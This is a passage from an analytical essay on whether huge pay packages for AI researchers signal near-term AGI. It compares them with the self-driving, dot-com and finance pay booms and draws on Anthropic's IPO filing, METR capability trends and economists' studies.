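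Facebook offered DeepMind's founders a bigger payout than the winning bidder did, Metz and colleagues report, but would not accept their conditions, which were a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, received $136 million from the sale, although DeepMind had not yet done anything of note, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

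In 2016, about two years after Google bought DeepMind, the company's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players, which most researchers had thought was another ten years away. A reader who took the purchase price as a sign of rapid progress would have been right about Go. A forecast about AGI can't be judged the same way, because Google announced no date for reaching it.

Both purchases were good forecasts of how big AI would become. By December 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, and investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Whether the purchases also pointed to the winner depends on the date. Google had bought both teams, but Ilya Sutskever of DNNresearch left to help found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT first. Three months after the release, Google's shares were down 11%, and many people thought it had lost. By March 2026, Axios' *How Google DeepMind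 is winning the AI financing race* (2026) had reported that Google's Gemini model had forced OpenAI into a "code red" to keep up. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, credits the sale with giving DeepMind a parent company rich enough to keep funding it.

These two successes are closer to one case than two, because Google bought both companies within a year for the same kind of technology, and the DNNresearch auction helped persuade Hassabis that he had to sell DeepMind.

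### The internet boom

The hiring boom of the late 1990s involved far more people, so economists can study what happened to them. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) reports that Swedish share prices rose by about 400% before peaking in March 2000, largely because of high hopes for the internet. After the crash, bankruptcies among Swedish technology companies surged. Investors were right that the internet would be important, but they were too early and often wrong about which companies would survive.

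#### What became of the French recruits

The best quantitative study of pay in this boom is Hombert and Matray's *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers’ Earnings* (2019). The study uses French payroll records that follow one worker in 24 from job to job, and covers skilled workers who took their first full-time job by age 30. The share of these workers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17.5% to 31% during the boom, then fell back to 19%.

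For each year t, they compared those who had started in the technology sector with those who had started elsewhere:

log(wage) = α + β × ICT + γ × X + error

ICT is 1 for someone whose first job was in the sector and 0 for everyone else. X stands for the worker's sex, starting age, starting year and occupation. The number of interest is β, which is roughly the percentage by which technology recruits earned more or less than similar people. Hombert and Matray estimated it for three groups:

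| First job | Starting pay compared with other sectors | Pay in 2015 compared with other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | About the same | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the boom | 2% lower | About the same |

High starting pay was a poor guide even to the workers' own later pay. Only one group started on lower pay than its peers, and it was also the only group not earning less than its peers by 2015, though its members had been working for fewer years by then. In total, the boom recruits earned 4.3% less than their peers up to 2015, or about €18,400 less each, with later years' earnings discounted at 5%.

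Hombert and Matray think the engineers' skills went out of date quickly because the technology was changing so fast. The relative decline affected engineers but not managers, and almost all of it happened while people stayed in the same job. An influx of weaker workers during the boom doesn't seem to explain the decline, because people who joined before the boom lost just as much. The loss was also similar among the recruits with the fastest and slowest wage growth, whereas such an influx should mainly have lowered wage growth at the bottom.

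The records do not include share options, which could matter a lot in a stock-market boom. Hombert and Matray tried to allow for this by assigning company profits either to the chief executive or to all the skilled staff, and the result hardly changed. That adjustment would still miss the gains of an engineer who sold options at the peak in 2000. People who moved abroad also drop out of the data, and some of the most successful may have gone to California.

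A 5% premium is also tiny beside the price of Otto or DNNresearch, so this is evidence about a hot labour market, not about extreme bids. Even so, it distinguishes the success of a technology from the value of the people hired to build it. Hombert and Matray (2020) accept in *Beware of tech bubbles* that demand for technology workers has grown since the mid-2000s and that the boom may have made the economy more productive, but the workers hired during the boom did not share in the gains.

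In the latest version of their paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray (2026) found that investors' money had gone disproportionately to the companies whose workers later suffered the largest falls in productivity. Easy money had let those companies pay high wages, so someone who chose companies for their generous funding or pay could have done worse than someone who chose at random.

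#### Swedish graduates

Liu's Swedish results are less gloomy. He compared people who studied computing with others who had similar school grades and attended the same high school and college. Computing graduates who started work in the boom earned a large premium. Those who graduated in the bust did about 24% (27 log points) worse, and the share finding work in technology fell from about 60% for the class of 2000 to 20% for the class of 2003.

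Ten years later the gap between the boom and bust graduates was only about 6%, largely because many of the bust graduates had moved into well-paid jobs elsewhere. Liu's findings and the French study's can both be right, because Liu followed people by what they had studied and the French study followed them by where they first worked. In both countries, the extra pay that employers offered at the height of the boom disappeared within a few years.

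### Virtual reality

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he hoped the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade. The division that makes Meta's headsets lost about $10 billion that year. That loss includes spending on hardware and marketing as well as pay, so it can't be used to calculate pay per employee.

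This forecast covers a decade that ends in 2031, so it can't be called late yet. It looks poor on size so far, because Meta's headsets have far fewer than a billion users. Anyone compiling cases today would have to leave the date blank, and leaving out unfinished cases can mislead if failures take longer to become certain than successes.

### A century of pay in finance

Pay can also stay high for years without a new technology to explain it. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared pay in American finance with pay in the rest of the private sector, excluding farming, from 1909 to 2006. They estimated what finance employees would have earned at the going rate for their education. Actual pay was close to that estimate from 1910 to 1920 and from 1950 to 1990, but about 50% above it in two periods, the decade after the mid-1920s and the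 years between the mid-1990s and 2006.

The first period includes the crash of 1929, and the second ended just before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Two cases are too few to establish that excessive pay predicts a crash. It would also have been little help in predicting when the 2007–2009 crisis would come, because by 2006 pay had been too high for about ten years.

Philippon and Reshef link high pay and skilled hiring in finance to looser regulation. They also find that greater risk explains about half of the recent pay premium, since employees whose income might collapse want more in good years. In an earlier draft, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), they attributed 30% to 50% of the recent pay gap between finance and other sectors to rents, meaning pay beyond what an employer would need to offer in a competitive market. None of these explanations requires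 the employer to have made a forecast. But nobody was waiting for finance to deliver a single product, so this case can't show whether high pay accurately predicts when a product will arrive.

### How far should an extreme bid move a belief?

Suppose that companies make extreme bids for engineers in 90% of the cases where a technology arrives on time, and in 60% of the cases where it is late. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of it arriving on time, and then sees extreme bids, should raise that estimate to:

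(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The bids are weak evidence because the ratio of the two percentages is only 1.5. Moving from 50% to 90% would require a ratio of 9, which would mean extreme bids in only 10% of late cases. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who began at 20% should move only to about 27%.

With the same percentages, a lack of extreme bids would be stronger evidence that a technology is far off than extreme bids would be that it's close. Companies would make no extreme bids in 10% of the on-time cases and 40% of the late ones, so the absence of such bids should lower a 50% estimate of on-time arrival to 20%.

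Repeating the calculation for every new deal would be a mistake, because companies copy and fear one another, and one sale can prompt the next, as Hassabis's decision shows. Three independent bids would raise the estimate from 50% to about 77%, but if the second and third bidders are reacting to the first, their bids add little evidence and the estimate should stay close to 60%.

The 90% and 60% are invented, and nobody has compiled the list of cases needed to replace them with real figures. The list would have to include technologies whose engineers got only ordinary pay, as well as deals that people have forgotten because nothing came of them. Whoever compiles it would also need to decide in advance what counts as arriving on time, since a first robotaxi service had started by the date Ford gave, but there was no large fleet by the date Uber gave.

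Such a list would have to be fairly long. With 20 on-time cases and 20 late ones, a true gap of 30 percentage points would be only just distinguishable from no gap, because the standard error would be about 13 points.

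## How is today's AI pay like the self-driving case, and how does it differ?

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher up to $1.5 billion, about six times what Waymo's lawyers said Anthony Levandowski's Uber shares were worth. As with Otto, the full amount depended on events that might never happen. But AI companies already have customers, which no robotaxi company had in 2016, so they can have good reason to pay a researcher millions even if they think AGI is far off.

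### What AI companies have offered and paid

| Recipient | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, from Meta | Up to $1.5 billion | Reported and contingent; he declined |
| A start-up co-founder, from Meta | $250 million over four years | Reported |
| Researchers at rival companies, from Meta | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | Meta disputes it |
| Windsurf, from Google | $2.4 billion | Reported; includes a technology licence |
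| Average Anthropic employee | $1.28 million a year | Calculated from a company filing |
| All holders of Anthropic staff awards | $232.5 billion in options and stock units | Calculated from a company filing; partly unvested |

Tulloch co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The $1.5 billion figure for Meta's offer to him assumed the highest possible bonuses and excellent performance by Meta's shares, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving, having delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

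Some later accounts leave out the conditions. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a package with "bonuses worth $1.5 billion". *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. The researcher is almost certainly Tulloch, but he refused that offer, and nobody outside Meta knows what he accepted.

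Reports of $100 million signing bonuses at Meta are disputed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both said that Meta was making huge offers, and Mann called them cheap compared with the value a researcher could create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), an essay on who sets the price of AI talent, describes all three positions. They may be partly compatible, since people repeating the story could easily call a package worth $100 million over several years a "signing bonus".

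Other offers were smaller but seem firmer. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Meta's largest packages were worth up to $300 million over four years, and recruits could spend much of that sooner than they could with the usual stock options. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, cites the reported $250 million offer. OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, a thousandth of the Tulloch figure.

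Companies have also acquired small teams, often without buying the whole start-up. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Google would pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. A month earlier Meta had paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and key members of his team. Dividing either sum by the number of recruits would give a poor estimate of their pay, because Google also got a licence and Meta got almost half of an operating business. Schneier and Sanders call such deals "reverse-acquihires". According to the Chinese essay, they can leave a start-up's ordinary employees with worthless options.

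#### Anthropic's filing

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Kabir reports that the company recorded $1.7 billion in employee compensation for the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million a year, averaged over all of its roughly 5,300 staff, not only its researchers. The New York Times put DeepMind's staff costs for 2016 at around $345,000 per employee.

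At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, the average was much larger, at roughly $44 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Fore also cites CNBC's finding that at least 400 early recruits would have $100 million or more. The average comes from staff awards that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), covered about 1.77 billion shares in options and 1.03 billion in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to people who stay long enough.

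At $83 each, the restricted stock units were worth about $85 billion, but their holders still had to complete the required service. Option holders also had to pay about $5.2 billion to turn their options into shares. Excluding the stock units and subtracting that cost lowers the average to about $27 million. That figure may still be too high for current staff, because some options may not have vested and former employees may hold others.

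### What the two booms have in common

Few people have done the work that AI companies most want to hire for. A Chinese headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* said only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. He has an interest in making them sound scarce, but a recruiter at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, also said its 2024 list of researchers worth hiring had only a few hundred names. The reason is similar to the one for self-driving. Only a few companies have enough chips for such training, so few people have had a chance to direct it.

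Employers also pay for what these people learned in their last job. Chinese researchers talk about a model's "recipe", meaning its size, its mix of training data and the methods that worked. A recruit who has seen a competitor's failed experiments can help a new employer avoid repeating them, without taking any files. John Bares hoped for similar help from Levandowski. The legal disputes have returned too. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

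Highly paid recruits still leave. The Chinese essay cites figures from the data provider People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Axios reports that several of Meta's most prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year, including Lilian Weng, who was returning to OpenAI.

Meta in 2025 was also a little like Uber in 2016, since both were trying to catch up. If the company furthest behind makes the highest offers, those offers may reflect its fear of the leaders more than how soon it expects to succeed.

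#### Pay that rises with a valuation

Most of the $44 million average came from a rise in Anthropic's share price, as with Google's bonus plan for its self-driving engineers. According to EconoTimes, the average option let its holder buy a share for $2.91. Companies normally set this price at the share's estimated value on the day they award the option, so the typical optioned share had gained:

$83 ÷ $2.91 ≈ 28.5 times

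One member of Google's team had a multiplier of 16. In both cases, an employer made a much smaller award years earlier, and a later valuation greatly increased its value. The $44 million therefore doesn't show what Anthropic thought it had to pay in November 2026 to hire or keep anyone.

According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $965 billion in May 2026. In February 2026 the company let staff sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, less than a quarter of the $1.5 trillion at which it went public.

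Anthropic's valuation is better evidence than Google's was, because outside investors paid $81 billion for shares at that price, while Google made its own estimate. But Anthropic's valuation is still unstable. EconoTimes reported that the shares opened 34% above the offering price on their first day. That rise added about $79 billion to the paper value of the staff awards, though it is unlikely that anyone's AGI timeline changed much that morning.

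Anthropic's staff also have much firmer claims to their pay than Otto's engineers had. Otto's engineers had to reach technical milestones, whereas Anthropic's staff have to stay in the job to receive their stock units. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company published its 2026 results.

#### One winner?

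Like Travis Kalanick at Uber, some people in AI expect a single winner. Axios reports that many of them believe their work could determine which company develops transformative AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

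A prospectus, like General Motors' presentation to investors, is better evidence of a company's beliefs than a conference speech. But the belief Mowshowitz describes is again about the stakes and doesn't include a date.

So far, the market has room for several companies. Sacra reports that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company with no serious competitors would have had less need to cut prices. Recursive self-improvement could still let one company pull ahead, but today's sales don't show that.

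### AI companies already have customers

In August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to Sacra. In 2016, nobody had paid for a robotaxi ride. Even in November 2026, Waymo provided only just over half a million rides a week.

Revenue is harder to dismiss than a user count, since users may pay nothing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before, but no robotaxi company has come close to this much revenue. Alphabet's Other Bets, which includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the same three months.

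AI companies can sell unreliable products because customers can usually check the work before they use it. A programmer can ask Anthropic's Claude Code to fix a bug, read the proposed change and reject it if it is wrong, losing some money and time. A robotaxi passenger can't check the ride before taking it, so Waymo had to make its cars very reliable before it could sell driverless rides.

This advantage doesn't extend to every use of AI. A hospital can't let software treat patients unsupervised just because most of its decisions are good. AI companies could therefore earn a great deal from office work and programming long before their systems can work alone where mistakes are dangerous. According to Sacra, the prospectus warns that the company's liability for a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. A large business in work that people check doesn't mean that AGI is near, just as sales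 of driver-assistance systems didn't mean that robotaxis were near.

### Progress that outsiders can measure

Outsiders can also follow AI's progress much more closely than they could follow the self-driving companies'. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and on new, harder tasks of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

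METR's tasks are mostly software work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range, including design, architecture and animation. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 41.3% in November 2026.

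Uber's self-driving team had no comparable results. In late 2020, its cars could apparently drive no farther without a problem than they could in early 2017.

Waymo is a more awkward comparison because its measured progress was fast. In its reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the rate at which its test drivers had to take over fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, equivalent to halving every six months. Yet even Waymo's first small public service was nearly four years away. Test results can therefore improve rapidly years before a service becomes widespread.

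#### How long reliability might take

METR's 27 hours is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and a car that finished half its trips would be useless as a taxi. A rough calculation shows how much difference a stricter standard makes. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. If it completes 27-hour tasks 50% of the time, the length it can complete 99% of the time is:

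27 hours × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.39 hours

That is about 23 minutes. To complete a 27-hour task with 99% reliability, the model would need to improve by a factor of 69, or about 6.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take:

6.1 × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months

Real tasks have harder and easier parts, and the trend could slow, so 22 months is only an illustration. But it is much shorter than the nine years between Steve Mahan's solo ride through Austin and the opening of Waymo's service there. If AI keeps improving at this pace, it could go from impressive to dependable much faster than self-driving cars did.

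AGI arriving soon is therefore more plausible now than a large robotaxi business by 2021 was in 2016. The robotaxi forecast depended on cars coping with situations they had not yet met. The case for early AGI has more evidence behind it, because AI models already do a large share of the freelance projects in a varied test, after doing almost none a year earlier. But it is far from certain that progress on well-defined projects will carry over to everything else a person can do.

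### People who have compared AI with self-driving

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has compared AI's progress to that of self-driving cars. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled taking a flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and concluding that the technology was very close. He called the years that followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before.

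Karpathy thought this applied most where mistakes do serious harm, and he included serious software engineering because a single error can expose people's private data. He accepted that mistakes matter less in many other jobs. He made his forecast of a decade in the month when the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The score has since risen to 41.3%, which is a large gain but still below the 90% that counts as his first nine.

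Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades. They treat inventing a method, building useful products and getting people to adopt them as separate steps, and expect each to take time. Self-driving cars are one of their examples, because companies can learn about dangerous situations only by putting cars on real roads, which they can do only gradually.

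About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but "AI as Normal Technology" cites an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The paper's account of slow adoption fits Waymo well, since Waymo started its first service by 2021, the date Ford had set for its own, but still has a small fleet. The account fits Anthropic less well, because businesses that increase their spending on a product twelvefold in a year are adopting it quickly, although some may be using it only for their easiest work.

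Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI before using it, and that doctors, lawyers and officials had already started using chatbots on their own. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies first use their systems to speed up their own research. In that case, AI could improve enormously before most businesses had reorganised their work around it.

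This second argument is the more serious challenge to the self-driving comparison. A laboratory doesn't need a licence, a map or a passenger's trust to let an AI system run experiments on its own computers, and most failed experiments hurt nobody. The disagreement is over how much companies can learn inside the laboratory. Progress could be very fast if it depends mainly on computing and clever ideas, but if it depends on watching AI do real work in hospitals, courts and factories, companies may have to expand as gradually as Waymo did.

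Timothy Lee, who compared the mood in AI with that of the self-driving industry in 2018, is closer to Karpathy's view. Pueyo treats $100 million pay packages as a clue to when AGI will arrive, but the arguments from Karpathy, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Alexander don't depend on what companies pay researchers.

### Why high AI pay doesn't require a belief in AGI

A company with large sales can justify an enormous salary through small improvements to its existing business. Take the $300 million package over four years, which works out at $75 million a year. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39.5 billion a year at that rate. To cover a salary of $75 million, a researcher would need to save only:

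$75 million ÷ $39.5 billion ≈ 0.2%

Someone working at Anthropic could make its models slightly cheaper to train or run this year. In the bid formula, the company can therefore count on some of the prize now, without discounting it for a long wait. General Motors couldn't do this with Cruise in 2016, because there were no robotaxi costs to cut or passengers to charge.

DeepLearning.AI's article similarly argues that a company spending tens of billions of dollars on data centre hardware might as well spend a small percentage of that on the people who use it. The Chinese essay adds that a company bidding for a researcher considers what it would lose if a rival hired them. It calls the resulting extra pay a "bottleneck premium", which goes to whichever skill is scarcest at the moment and disappears when that skill is no longer scarce.

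According to the essay, pay will probably come under pressure if companies run short of cash, cut their spending on data centres and find it harder to borrow at about the same time. None of those events would be evidence about AGI. Salaries could fall sharply in a credit squeeze while models kept improving.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it can pay its staff from current sales. Compensation was $1.7 billion, about 10% of the quarter's revenue. The company's preferred measure of profit doesn't help here because it leaves out stock-based pay. Under ordinary accounting, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but that included about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion after stock-based pay.

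#### The spending behind the salaries

If high salaries make sense because companies spend so much on computers, that spending may itself reflect a belief in AGI. The four largest cloud companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to the Chinese essay. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for computing and infrastructure.

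These contracts are better evidence than pay, because they have payment dates and Anthropic owes the money even if its plans go wrong. According to Sacra, about $70 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $378 billion more falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. Anthropic must therefore expect its sales to grow a great deal within a few years, or expect investors to keep covering the difference.

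But growth on that scale doesn't require AGI either. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise to about 1.7 times its recent rate just to match those later payments, with nothing left for other expenses. It rose by nearly half in a single quarter of 2026. Someone who expected AI to remain a very good assistant to programmers and office workers could sign the same contracts.

#### When the product may replace the researcher

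AI researchers have reason to fear that success will make them unnecessary. According to Axios, some of them think they have limited time to command such pay, because AI systems may take over more of their work. Uber's engineers had no reason to fear this, because a self-driving car can't design the next one.

If AI can take over its researchers' jobs, higher pay could suggest that a company expects this to happen later rather than sooner, the reverse of the usual reading. Suppose a company thinks a researcher is worth $75 million a year but expects AI to do the job after two years. It should then offer $150 million for a four-year contract, while a company that expects to need the researcher for all four years could offer $300 million. The company with the shorter timeline would pay less, unless it also thought those two years would decide which company won.

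Researchers who expect to lose their bargaining power soon, by contrast, should ask for cash now and shares that vest quickly. Meta has offered large sums in cash, and OpenAI has shortened its vesting schedule for new employees. Researchers with short timelines would want these terms, but OpenAI shortened its vesting to fend off recruiters, so ordinary competition explains the change just as well.

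Companies may also overestimate what one person can add. Schneier and Sanders argue that the highest offers rely on a myth of the lone genius, and they cite research showing that papers by larger teams tend to have more influence. Research on scientific papers doesn't measure what a researcher is worth to Meta, and a star can be valuable because they improve a team. But if Schneier and Sanders are right, some of today's packages reflect an overestimate of individuals rather than a belief about AGI.

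Pay for AI researchers is therefore likely to be weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than pay for self-driving engineers was about when robotaxis would. Self-driving engineers could also work on other products, such as driver assistance, but most of the payoff described by the companies bidding for them was still in the future. Outsiders can also see much of what drives AI pay. When a new model does well, scores on METR's tests rise, customers buy more and rivals raise their offers. For someone who has already taken the model's performance into account, the higher offers are new evidence only to the extent that they reflect what employers know from unreleased models.

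Pay would be more informative at a company with nothing else to sell. When Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would do nothing else until then. Current customers couldn't explain a large, guaranteed cash salary there. Even so, the company's investors might be willing to wait 15 years, or might hope to sell it to a larger laboratory long before it finished. By the summer of 2025, Meta had hired away the company's chief executive.
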